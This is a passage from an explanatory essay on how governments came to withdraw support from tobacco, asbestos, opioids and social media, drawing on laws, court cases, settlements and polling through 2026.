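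The arrangement ended when fewer people had a reason to defend it. The number of tobacco farms fell from 330,000 in 1964 to about 57,000 in 2002. Manufacturers needed American growers less, because imported leaf rose from 6 percent of the tobacco in American cigarettes in 1950 to about 40 percent in 1993. Growers saw demand for their leaf shrinking, and many preferred a payment now to a quota that would keep losing value.

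On October 22, 2004, President Bush signed a law that ended tobacco quotas and price supports and paid growers and quota owners $9.6 billion over ten years. Tobacco manufacturers and importers funded the payments. Congress left out a proposal to give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes.

Tobacco farmers still buy federally subsidized crop insurance. The subsidy was about $81 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Support for Tobacco and the 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). A farm bill that a House committee approved in 2026 would make tobacco eligible again for money from the fund that used to finance price support.

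### Taking the decision away from Congress

Campaigners who could not win in Congress turned to cities and states. In the early 1970s nonsmokers' groups began demanding smoke-free air. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and by 1988 more than 300 communities had similar rules. Two scientific reviews in 1986, one of them the Surgeon General's, concluded that other people's smoke causes lung cancer. Cigarette makers had long argued that adults choose to smoke, but that argument did not cover waiters and children who breathed other people's smoke.

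The same argument had protected the companies in court. Smokers had sued since the 1950s and lost, largely because jurors thought the smokers had chosen the risk. State attorneys general found a way around this in the 1990s. The states had paid to treat sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and had not chosen the risk themselves. Between 1993 and 1998, almost every state sued to recover the money.

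An attorney general can sue without a vote of the legislature, and voters in most states elect the attorney general separately from the governor. Mississippi's governor went to court to stop the attorney general's suit and failed. The tobacco companies had spent decades building influence in Congress and the state capitols, but they had to defend these suits before judges and juries.

The companies' own files also counted against them in court. In the early 1990s an employee of a law firm working for the industry leaked a large set of papers, and Minnesota's lawsuit later forced the release of millions of pages. They showed that the companies had long known nicotine was addictive while denying it in public, though they added little to what doctors already knew about cancer. An addicted smoker whom the manufacturer had misled no longer looked like someone who had freely accepted a risk. At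 a congressional hearing in 1994, seven chief executives said under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. By March 1997, 92 percent of Americans told the Harris poll that tobacco companies knew smoking caused cancer even if they did not admit it.

The documents therefore changed who took the blame more than they changed the medical case. The federal government also used them in a civil racketeering suit against the tobacco companies, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

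In June 1997, 41 attorneys general and the tobacco companies announced a national deal that would have given the FDA authority over tobacco, restricted advertising and limited future lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress, and health groups feared that the limits on lawsuits would help the industry most. In 1998 the Senate spent several weeks debating a tougher bill, which the industry fought, and then rejected it.

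On November 23, 1998, the tobacco companies and 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which needed only the approval of state courts. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards and limit sponsorships. Four states had already settled separately, which brought the total to about $246 billion. The Surgeon General's 2000 report calls this approach "regulation through litigation", and the states later used it against opioid makers.

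Regulating tobacco through a legal settlement has drawbacks. The payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so states gained a financial interest in people continuing to smoke, and most spent the money on things other than reducing smoking. A settlement also binds only those who sign it, and the lawyers who negotiate it were not elected to write national health policy.

The FDA also tried to act without Congress. In August 1996 it issued rules on sales to minors and on advertising, treating cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. The Supreme Court ruled by 5 to 4 on March 21, 2000, that Congress had never given it that authority. Congress, which had passed a Tobacco Control Act in 1934 to keep tobacco prices up, finally gave the FDA the authority in June 2009 through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

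### When did the United States turn against tobacco?

By the definition used here, the best date for the federal turn against tobacco is October 2004, when growers lost the price support that had been the center of federal help since the 1930s. The 1971 ban on broadcast advertising is the earliest defensible date, but it left companies free to sell the same product to the same people and may have helped them. For manufacturers alone, 2009 is the better date. The 1998 settlement hurt them more than any of these three events, but it doesn't count as a national decision because states made it.

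By the first measure, the turn took 71 years from the 1933 act, or almost four centuries if colonial support counts. By the second, it took 54 years.

### Asbestos: strong evidence, weak rules

Asbestos is a group of minerals whose fibers do not burn. Manufacturers put them in insulation, cement, floor tiles and brakes. Inhaled fibers cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually appears several decades after first exposure.

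British factory inspectors described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. In 1930 two British officials, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos textile workers they examined had scarred lungs, and that the share rose with years of work. In 1931 Britain ordered factories to control the dust. US military planners, by contrast, had listed asbestos as a critical material by 1940, and the Navy insulated its warships with it while millions of Americans worked in the shipyards.

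The 1930 evidence linked the harm to dusty factories, which better ventilation might have fixed. In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, and colleagues showed that asbestos also harmed people who only installed it. Of the 632 insulation workers they followed, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when about 7 such deaths were expected. This study is the fairest start for the second clock in North America, because its evidence was strong, it drew wide press coverage and it concerned ordinary use of the product.

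Lawsuits did more than regulators to shrink the industry. State compensation laws generally stopped workers from suing their employers, so they sued the manufacturers. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, because manufacturers had failed to warn of the danger. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, credits that case with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation. In 1977 lawyers obtained letters between executives from the 1930s. In one, the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Letters like this let juries award punitive damages as well as compensation. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still solvent, because of the claims it expected.

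American asbestos use fell by more than 90 percent between 1973 and 1991. New workplace limits and a 1973 federal ban on most spraying of asbestos in buildings contributed, but no general ban was in force. Manufacturers tried to move the dispute from the courts back to Congress, much as the tobacco companies had in 1997. A bill to replace asbestos lawsuits with a $140 billion trust fund died in the Senate in 2006.

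### A ban that took two attempts

In July 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule. The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome way of reducing a risk, and the judges held that it had not seriously examined anything milder than a ban. They also thought some of the bans cost too much, remarking that these would save fewer Americans than would die from swallowing toothpicks.

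After the ruling, the EPA largely gave up on banning asbestos or other chemicals under that law. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, a campaign group, blames the ruling for decades of further exposure. It is probably right about the remaining users, such as chlorine plants and importers of brake parts, but by 1991 the lawsuits had already eliminated most of the market the rule was meant to close.

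In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported, with deadlines ranging from months to years. The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

The ban then survived a change of government. In mid-2025 the Trump administration's EPA said it would reconsider the rule, and the Fifth Circuit paused the case for six months at the agency's request. In July the EPA dropped that plan and went on to defend the rule. Olin, one of three American companies still using asbestos in manufacturing, withdrew its challenge in May 2026 (Borst 2026, *Chemical company drops challenge to EPA asbestos ban*).

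On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the remaining challenges to the ban, which came from chemical associations that thought it went too far and from a union and health groups that thought it did not go far enough. Writing for the three judges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Engelhardt (2026) found that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The court did not decide whether the EPA had justified the ban. Engelhardt noted that another panel of the court had struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits earlier that year, so the ban may have survived because the chemical associations did not properly document harm to their members.

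### Quebec, 2012

Canada was for decades one of the world's largest producers of asbestos, nearly all of it from Quebec. In 1978 Quebec's government, led by the Parti Québécois, set up a state company to buy into the industry. From 1984 the federal and provincial governments helped to fund the Asbestos Institute, a Montreal group that promoted the mineral abroad and joined the lawsuit against the American ban. Canada challenged France's asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. While the federal government was paying to remove asbestos from its own Parliament buildings, Canada repeatedly blocked a proposal to list chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty that makes exporters of listed chemicals inform the importing country and get its consent.

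Both remaining mines had stopped producing by the end of 2011. On June 29, 2012, Quebec's Liberal government confirmed a C$58 million loan to reopen one of them, the Jeffrey mine, which was expected to create several hundred jobs. The premier then called an election. Pauline Marois, the leader of the Parti Québécois, promised to cancel the loan and spend the money on other work for the region, and won a minority government on September 4.

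The federal government reacted before Marois took office. On September 14 Christian Paradis, the industry minister, whose district included the other mining town, announced that Canada would stop opposing the listing of chrysotile. Paradis blamed Marois's decision and offered up to C$50 million to help the region find other work. The two governments had gone in eleven weeks from financing a mine to ending their support. A full national ban on asbestos followed at the end of 2018.

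The election determined when support ended, but the industry was already weak. Its mines were idle, its customers were abroad, and Canada's medical associations had turned against it. Few bodies could block the change, because a provincial cabinet can cancel a loan by itself and the federal cabinet decides Canada's position on a treaty. The offer of money for the region also made the decision easier to accept, much as the buyout had for American tobacco growers eight years earlier.

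### The two clocks

Each row below runs to a different decision, so the figures depend on which one counts as the turn.

| Case and decision | Support began | Strong public evidence | First clock | Second clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tobacco, end of price support, 2004 | 1933 | 1950 | 71 years | 54 years |
| US tobacco, FDA authority, 2009 | 1933 | 1950 | 76 years | 59 years |
| US asbestos, first general ban, 1989 | about 1940 | 1964 | about 49 years | 25 years |
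| US asbestos, first lasting ban, 2024 | about 1940 | 1964 | about 84 years | 60 years |
| Canadian asbestos, end of federal backing, 2012 | 1984 | 1964 | 28 years | 48 years |

By the definition used here, the United States turned against asbestos in 1989, when the EPA decided to end the core business, even though a court later undid most of that decision. Canada's first clock is shorter than its second because the federal government began funding the Asbestos Institute twenty years after Selikoff's study. Starting the second clock with the British report of 1930 instead of Selikoff's study would add 34 years to each of the three asbestos figures.

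## Harm that regulators helped to spread: opioids

Opioids are a family of drugs that includes morphine, oxycodone, heroin and fentanyl. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether an opioid painkiller may go on sale, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides how much of it all manufacturers together may make each year. From 1995 to 2013 the two federal agencies let the market grow several times over, while overdose deaths rose almost every year.

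Government support for opioids was less deliberate than its support for nuclear power. But federal health programs bought the drugs in large quantities and officials urged doctors to treat pain more seriously, which is enough to count as championing.

### Approval and encouragement

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's tablet that releases oxycodone over twelve hours. According to the FDA's timeline, officials expected less abuse because a drug that enters the blood slowly gives no sudden rush. A similar morphine tablet had been on sale since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. Officials did not foresee that people would crush the tablets and snort or swallow them, which releases the whole dose at once.

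Regulators also knew little about how the drug affected patients who took it for years. In *FDA Requires Major Changes to Opioid Pain Medication Labeling to Emphasize Risks*, a 2025 announcement of new warnings, the agency acknowledged that it had no study data on long-term use in many of the types of patients who later received OxyContin.

Studies had found that doctors undertreated chronic pain. From 1996 many in medicine called pain the "fifth vital sign", to be checked like pulse and temperature, as Farm and Dairy's *How We Got Here* recounts. The federal hospital system for veterans adopted the slogan in 1999, and Congress named the ten years from 2001 the Decade of Pain Control and Research. None of this required doctors to prescribe opioids, but a prescription was the quickest way to respond. Yearly OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2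 million in 2002.

### A quota that followed demand

The DEA's production quota was supposed to keep legal drugs out of the illegal market. Each year the agency estimates how much of a drug the country needs for medicine, research and export, partly from FDA figures, and caps production at that amount. But prescriptions are the most obvious evidence of medical need, so if doctors prescribe too much, the estimate rises and so does the cap.

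The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) examined how the DEA regulated opioids. In 2002 the DEA set the oxycodone production quota below what Purdue wanted. It then raised the quota from 34,482 kilograms that year to 153,750 in 2013, an increase of 346 percent. It cut the quota slightly over the next three years, then by about a quarter for 2017. DEA rules already let the administrator consider "any relevant factor", so the agency could have taken abuse into account much earlier when setting the quota.

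Several things made a reversal harder than for a product the government had merely tolerated. The two agencies shared the decision, so each could treat the other's judgment as settled. Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reports that when towns and states sued, the companies answered that the DEA had permitted their production levels. Officials also described the problem mainly as diversion, the leak of legal drugs to people without a proper prescription, which drew attention to thieves and crooked clinics and away from ordinary prescribing. And many patients in severe pain needed the drugs, so any cut would hurt some of them.

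The inspector general also found that the DEA made poor use of information. Manufacturers and distributors must report suspicious orders, but the DEA's central database held reports from only 8 of about 1,400 companies. When inspectors asked for the reports that other companies had sent to field offices, the DEA could not find them.

### Official acts, prescriptions and deaths

The prescription figures below come from the *U.S. Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps* of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which start in 2006. The death figures come from *National Drug Overdose (OD) Deaths, 1999-2020* (2022). The last column includes deaths of people who had also taken heroin or fentanyl.

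| Year | Official act | Opioid prescriptions (millions) | Deaths involving any opioid | Deaths involving prescription opioids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | FDA puts its strongest warning on OxyContin; DEA starts an action plan against its abuse | no figure | 9,496 | 4,770 |
| 2007 | Purdue pleads guilty to misbranding | 228.5 | 18,516 | 12,796 |
| 2013 | DEA's oxycodone quota peaks | 247.1 | 25,052 | 14,145 |
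| 2014 | DEA tightens the rules on hydrocodone | 241.0 | 28,647 | 14,838 |
| 2016 | CDC advises restraint; Congress makes DEA suspensions harder; DEA cuts the next year's quota | 214.9 | 42,249 | 17,087 |
| 2017 | The administration declares an emergency | 191.9 | 47,600 | 17,029 |
| 2018 | Congress passes a broad opioid law | 168.2 | 46,802 | 14,975 |

Purdue's guilty plea in 2007 did little to slow opioid sales. A Purdue affiliate and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin, which the company had marketed as less addictive than it was, and the penalties came to $634 million. Because the affiliate entered the company's plea, Purdue Pharma itself could keep selling to federal health programs. Doctors wrote 27 million more opioid prescriptions in 2012, the peak year, than in 2007.

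Prescriptions began to fall in 2013, before most of the federal restrictions. State officials and the DEA probably contributed by closing dozens of Florida clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone. Deaths kept rising because heroin and then illegally made fentanyl replaced pills as the main cause.

### Tightening and loosening in 2016

On March 15, 2016, the CDC published a guideline advising family doctors to try other treatments before opioids for chronic pain, and to avoid daily doses equivalent to 90 milligrams of morphine or more unless they could justify them. Two days later the Senate passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act without a recorded vote. The act made it harder for the DEA to stop companies that supplied the illegal market. The House also passed it, and President Obama signed it in April. In October the DEA announced its first large quota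 cut.

The act concerned the immediate suspension order, which stops a company, pharmacy or doctor from handling controlled drugs before any hearing. The DEA already had to show an "imminent danger" to the public, and the act defined this to require a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious harm or drug abuse. Higham and Bernstein (2017), in *The drug industry's triumph over the DEA*, an investigation by The Washington Post and *60 Minutes*, reported that a lobbying campaign had won the change, which effectively took away the agency's most potent weapon against large drug companies.

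The inspector general's figures make the law look less decisive, because suspension orders had already fallen sharply before it passed. The DEA issued 59 in fiscal year 2011, 45 in 2012, 14 in 2013 and only 5 in 2015, the last full year before the act. It issued 10 in 2016 and 6 in 2017. The DEA's lawyers became more cautious after February 2012, when a federal judge temporarily blocked an order against the distributor Cardinal Health and criticized the agency's evidence. The end of the Florida operations also explains part of the drop, since 65 of the 142 orders from 2010 to 2012 were in that state. Lobbying may still have mattered, because Congress wrote the DEA's caution into law when the agency could otherwise have dropped it.

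Critics of nuclear power had benefited from being able to take their case to several parts of government, but with opioids this also helped the industry. While health officials became stricter, companies found more sympathy in Congress, where the bill's title presented it as protection for patients.

### What the press changed

The investigation appeared on October 15, 2017. Two days later Representative Tom Marino of Pennsylvania, the bill's sponsor, withdrew as President Trump's nominee to lead national drug policy, and Senator Claire McCaskill called for the law's repeal, according to KFF Health News' *Drug Czar Nominee Withdraws Following Reports That He Helped Undermine DEA's Power* (2017). Congress did not repeal the law, and the DEA still uses suspension orders under it. One such order, at issue in a 2026 case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, was against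 a pharmacy that had allegedly filled hundreds of opioid prescriptions for about forty fictitious patients.

The administration declared a public health emergency on October 26, eleven days after the story, but Trump had already promised a declaration in August. The declaration brought little new money because the public health emergency fund held only about $57,000.

The Washington Post and a West Virginia newspaper publisher did not obtain the DEA's shipment data until July 2019, after a court fight. The data, which the agency had collected for years, showed that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 through 2012.

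### Dating the turn

The best date for the turn is October 2014, when the DEA moved products containing hydrocodone, then the most prescribed opioid, into the strictest category for drugs with a medical use. Patients could no longer get refills, and doctors could no longer phone in most prescriptions. An FDA committee had backed the change in January 2013. Total opioid prescriptions fell by 14 million in 2015, more than twice the previous year's drop.

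Someone who thinks this restricted the business too little would date the turn to the quota cut of October 2016, though much of that cut only removed a reserve that the DEA had added to guard against shortages. The CDC guideline was not binding. The law of October 2018, which the Senate passed 98 to 1, dealt mostly with addiction treatment, but it also required the DEA to lower quotas to account for diversion and to build a working database of suspicious orders.

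The first clock starts in December 1995, when the FDA approved OxyContin. The fairest start for the second is July 2001. By then, emergency room visits for oxycodone overdoses had more than doubled in two years, the DEA had drawn up its first plan aimed at a single brand, and the FDA had put its new warning on the label.

| Decision that counts as the turn | First clock | Second clock |
|---|---|---|
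| Hydrocodone rules, October 2014 | 18 years 10 months | 13 years 3 months |
| Quota cut, October 2016 | 20 years 10 months | 15 years 3 months |
| Opioid law, October 2018 | 22 years 10 months | 17 years 3 months |

Thirteen years is much shorter than the 54 that tobacco took. An overdose kills within hours and a coroner records the drug, so the industry could not spend decades disputing whether its product caused the deaths, and instead argued about who was to blame for them.

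### The settlements

States, cities and counties sued the industry, using the method that had worked against tobacco companies. Three large distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2022 to pay up to $26 billion, and total settlements from all companies have since passed $50 billion.

Purdue's case took longest. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and pleaded guilty again in 2020, this time to defrauding the United States and paying illegal kickbacks. In 2024 the Supreme Court struck down its first settlement, which shielded its owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. Under the replacement, worth $7.4 billion, the family pays about $6.5 billion over 15 years, and creditors who keep their claims against the Sacklers receive less. About $850 million goes to individuals and families, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod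 for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*.

The settlement took effect on May 1, 2026. Purdue shut down that day (Knauth 2026, Reuters), and a new nonprofit, Knoa Pharma, replaced it to work on treating addiction. Disputes over collecting the money continue, and on October 28 a bankruptcy judge refused to stop the Connecticut mansion of Richard Sackler, a former head of Purdue, from being sold to help pay for the settlement (Colliander 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*). Smaller deals with pharmacy chains and drug makers were still awaiting court approval in 2026.

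### Did the turn hurt patients?

Critics accuse the government of acting too late and then too bluntly. Insurers, pharmacies and state legislatures turned the CDC's suggested doses into fixed limits, and some doctors cut off patients who had taken opioids for years. In April 2019 the FDA warned that stopping suddenly had led to withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. The AMA, the country's largest doctors' association, notes that opioid prescriptions have fallen 51.8 percent since 2012 and argues that limits may have done all the good they can.

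The guideline's defenders reply that it was voluntary and did not apply to cancer or end-of-life care, so the harm came from people who misused it. This is a fair defense of the text but a weaker one of the CDC, which could have expected cautious insurers and state officials to treat a published number as a rule. The agency removed the dose figures from its main recommendations when it revised the guideline in 2022.

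A more serious criticism is that restrictions pushed dependent patients toward heroin and fentanyl. A presidential commission raised this possibility in 2017, citing scarcer, more expensive pills and a harder-to-crush version of OxyContin introduced in 2010. The timing fits the new tablet better than the federal turn against opioids, since heroin deaths rose from 3,036 in 2010 to 8,257 in 2013, before the hydrocodone rules took effect.

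Fentanyl also killed many people who may never have been pain patients. Deaths involving both cocaine and synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose from 245 in 2013 to 13,903 in 2020. Deaths involving prescription opioids but no synthetic ones fell from 14,251 in 2011 to 7,790 in 2020. The restrictions therefore probably prevented some deaths and led to others, but neither number can be worked out from the national totals.

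Estimated overdose deaths involving opioids have since fallen from 55,296 in 2024 to 44,564 in 2025, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Regulators would have avoided much of the dilemma by acting in 2001, because far fewer patients depended on the pills then and fentanyl was still rare in the illegal supply.

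## Public opinion turns before the law does: social media

Nuclear power lost its sponsor in Washington while most Americans still approved of it. With social media, public opinion has turned first. Most Americans have seen the platforms' effect on the country as negative since at least 2020. The companies still have the legal shield that Congress gave internet services in 1996, and no federal law limits teenagers' access to the platforms.

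### A shield from 1996

President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act on February 8, 1996. It was meant mainly to keep indecent material on the internet away from children, and the Supreme Court struck down most of that part a year later. Section 230 of the act, which survived, says an internet service is not legally the publisher of what its users post. It also lets the service remove material without becoming liable for what it leaves up. Congress wrote the rule with online forums in mind, before Facebook existed, but it suited social media companies even better because nearly everything they show comes from users.

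American officials supported the platforms. In June 2009 the State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that protesters in Iran could keep using it, and in April 2011 President Obama held a town hall at Facebook's headquarters. American trade negotiators promoted legal protection for platforms from liability for what their users post, and put a version of it into the 2018 agreement with Canada and Mexico. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that tax or fine American technology companies.

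### How the public changed its mind

The Pew Research Center has for years asked Americans whether technology companies have a positive or negative effect on "the way things are going in the country". Heimlich's *Macs Not Goldman Sachs* reports that in about 2010, 68 percent answered "positive", which practically tied technology companies with small business as the most admired institution in the survey.

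The share of Americans who saw technology companies' impact as positive fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019, while the share who saw it as negative rose from 17 to 33 percent, according to the Benton Institute's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*. UPI (2019) reported that positive answers fell from 72 to 44 percent among Republicans and from 74 to 54 percent among Democrats. The question covers all technology companies, including those that make phones or deliver parcels, so it is only a rough measure of opinion about social media.

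When Pew asked again in July 2021, positive views among Republicans had fallen from 58 to 38 percent in two years, while Democrats had become more favorable (Van Green 2021, *Republicans increasingly critical of several major U.S. institutions*). The 58 percent comes from a different 2019 survey than the 44 percent above, so the two series cannot be combined, but both show a decline among Republicans.

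In a February 2024 Pew survey, 64 percent of Americans thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, the same share as in 2020, and 78 percent thought the companies had too much political power, up from 72 percent. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) shows that the two parties disliked the companies for different reasons. Among Republicans, 93 percent thought the platforms probably censored political views and 71 percent thought big technology companies favored liberals. Only 45 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation of these companies, compared with 60 percent of Democrats.

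### Ten years of hearings

The 2016 presidential election ended the industry's good relations with Washington. In 2017 Facebook acknowledged that posts from a Russian influence operation might have reached 126 million Americans. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress on April 10 and 11.

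On the second day of that testimony, Trump signed the first law to narrow Section 230. The law removed the section's legal protection from services that knowingly help sex traffickers, and it affected dating and classified-ad sites far more than Facebook. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking privacy promises. In 2020 it sued to break up the company but lost in November 2025.

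In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. In one of them, company researchers reported that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three of the teenage girls who already had them. Haugen testified to the Senate in October. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never brought it to a vote.

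Two other federal laws passed in these years, but neither changed how the American platforms earn money. A law passed in April 2024 forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell control of its American business. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* (2026) reports that the sale closed on January 22, 2026, and left the former owner with 19.9 percent. A law passed in May 2025 requires platforms to take down intimate images published without the subject's consent.

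### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands and found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little to gain by opposing the managers. Lawmakers and reporters deferred to the managers' expertise, and the managers helped draft the rules.

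On this account an industry can be unpopular and still win, because the outcome depends on how many voters would change their vote over the issue. A poll that asks only for approval or disapproval doesn't measure that. Polling on regulation by Pew Research Center (2024) fits this account. The share of Americans who wanted major technology companies regulated more was 51 percent in 2018, 47 in 2020, 56 in 2021, 44 in 2022 and 51 again in 2024. The 12-point fall came over the year in which the Haugen documents appeared.

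Poll answers also depend heavily on the question. In late 2025, 56 percent of the people Change Research polled opposed any government role in overseeing or regulating the major platforms. In August 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent thought social media companies needed firmer oversight (Lange and Rozen 2026, *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies*). Two large jury verdicts against Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, came between the polls and may have moved some people. Opinions that shift this much within a year are probably not very firm.

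Platforms have a further protection that takeover-proof managers lacked, because their customers like the product. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70 percent said their time on social media was fun. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) found that 35 percent thought social media had been good for their own lives and 30 percent thought it had been bad. Culpepper and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that such users can become a company's allies when a government threatens its service. That happened in January 2012, when websites including Google and Wikipedia urged users to protest against an online piracy bill, and Congress dropped it within days.

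According to Culpepper's later work with Taeku Lee, scandals can draw public attention to an issue, though usually only for a while. Like nuclear accidents, they have the most effect when someone already has a proposal ready. California passed a broad privacy law in June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica story. It did so because a property developer had collected enough signatures to put a stricter version on the ballot, which created a deadline that Congress did not face.

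### Why children changed the politics

Republicans who object to censorship and Democrats who object to false information want opposite changes to Section 230, but both can support an age limit without giving anything up. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 56 percent of Americans favored banning under-16s from social media, 21 percent opposed it and 23 percent were unsure. Support for making platforms verify ages rose from 71 percent in 2023 to 78 percent in 2026, and support for limits on minors' time rose from 69 to 78 percent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 74 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats backed laws requiring age checks to keep out under-16s.

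Children's use of social media also undercuts the argument that users choose the product freely, much as secondhand smoke undercut it for cigarettes. The issue also has persistent campaigners. In February 2026, a "Lost Screen Memorial" in Los Angeles marked bereaved parents' losses with giant smartphones showing pictures of 50 children who had died because of online harm, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

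### Australia's age limit and its imitators

In Australia, a social media age limit became a prominent issue before an election. The opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised one in June 2024, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese adopted the idea in September. Newspapers owned by News Corp, which was also in a dispute with the platforms over advertising and payment for news, campaigned for a limit. The government introduced the bill on November 21, and Parliament passed it eight days later with the opposition's votes. The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million, and parents cannot waive the limit. It took effect on December 10, 2025.

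Other governments followed quickly, though announcing a law is much easier than making one work. The table shows the first firm step that each of several countries took and how long after the Australian Parliament's vote it came.

| Country | Step | Date | Months after Australia's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Government and other parties agree on a limit of 15, with exceptions | November 2025 | 12 |
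| Malaysia | Government announces a limit of 16 | November 2025 | 12 |
| France | National Assembly votes for a limit of 15 | January 2026 | 14 |
| Spain | Prime minister announces a limit of 16 | February 2026 | 15 |
| Indonesia | Government starts to apply a limit of 16 on platforms it considers high-risk | March 2026 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | Government moves to bar under-16s | June 2026 | 19 |

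*The UK has just banned social media for under-16s* (Husain, 2026) gives the British date. Not every country was simply copying Australia. France passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for users under 15, but it never took effect because it conflicted with European Union law. A national majority in Europe is therefore not always enough to bring such a law into force. Australia probably influenced other countries mainly by showing that a government could pass such a law against the companies' wishes without losing the services.

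It is less clear whether Australia's law works. Meta removed 1,536,000 Australian accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), but the company counts accounts rather than children, and regulators say many teenagers are still on social media. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, in which 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or opened at least one. Their daily use was about the same as that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small and the two groups were different people, but Albanese seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. By June 2026 the government was giving priority to tightening the law, according to the Associated Press' *Australia plans to strengthen laws banning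 children from social media* (2026).

### American juries and a settlement

In the United States, the breakthrough came in court. Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what users post, so lawyers sued over features the companies had designed, such as endless scrolling and notifications. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for breaking state consumer protection law (Good Morning America, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child. It was the first time a jury had held social media apps responsible in this way, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

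The Los Angeles award was $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta liable for 70 percent. That is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar suits were waiting. A Kentucky school district settled with Snap, TikTok, YouTube and finally Meta in May, just before its trial. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that school districts' suits alone could in theory expose the companies to almost $400 billion (Claims Journal, 2026). The trial judge rejected the companies' requests to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*), and both appealed in July. An appeals court could still hold that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects a platform's design, which would weaken the other cases.

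Meta settled with most states without waiting for the appeal. On August 6 a New Mexico court ordered it to pay a further $567 million into a mental health fund for teenagers and to change its platforms. A federal trial brought by 29 states began in Oakland the following week, and Meta said the penalties in that case might reach $1.4 trillion. On August 26, in the trial's second week, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes terms that a court can enforce.

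Under the settlement, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion only if its main competitors accept comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). News From The States identifies the competitors as TikTok and YouTube and says the protections include a one-hour daily limit for young users. Meta will tighten its own daily limits for teenagers only if both companies agree. Meta now has a reason to want its rivals under the same restrictions, so it may lobby for the kind of uniform rule it used to resist. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement does not resolve the suits by individuals and school districts.

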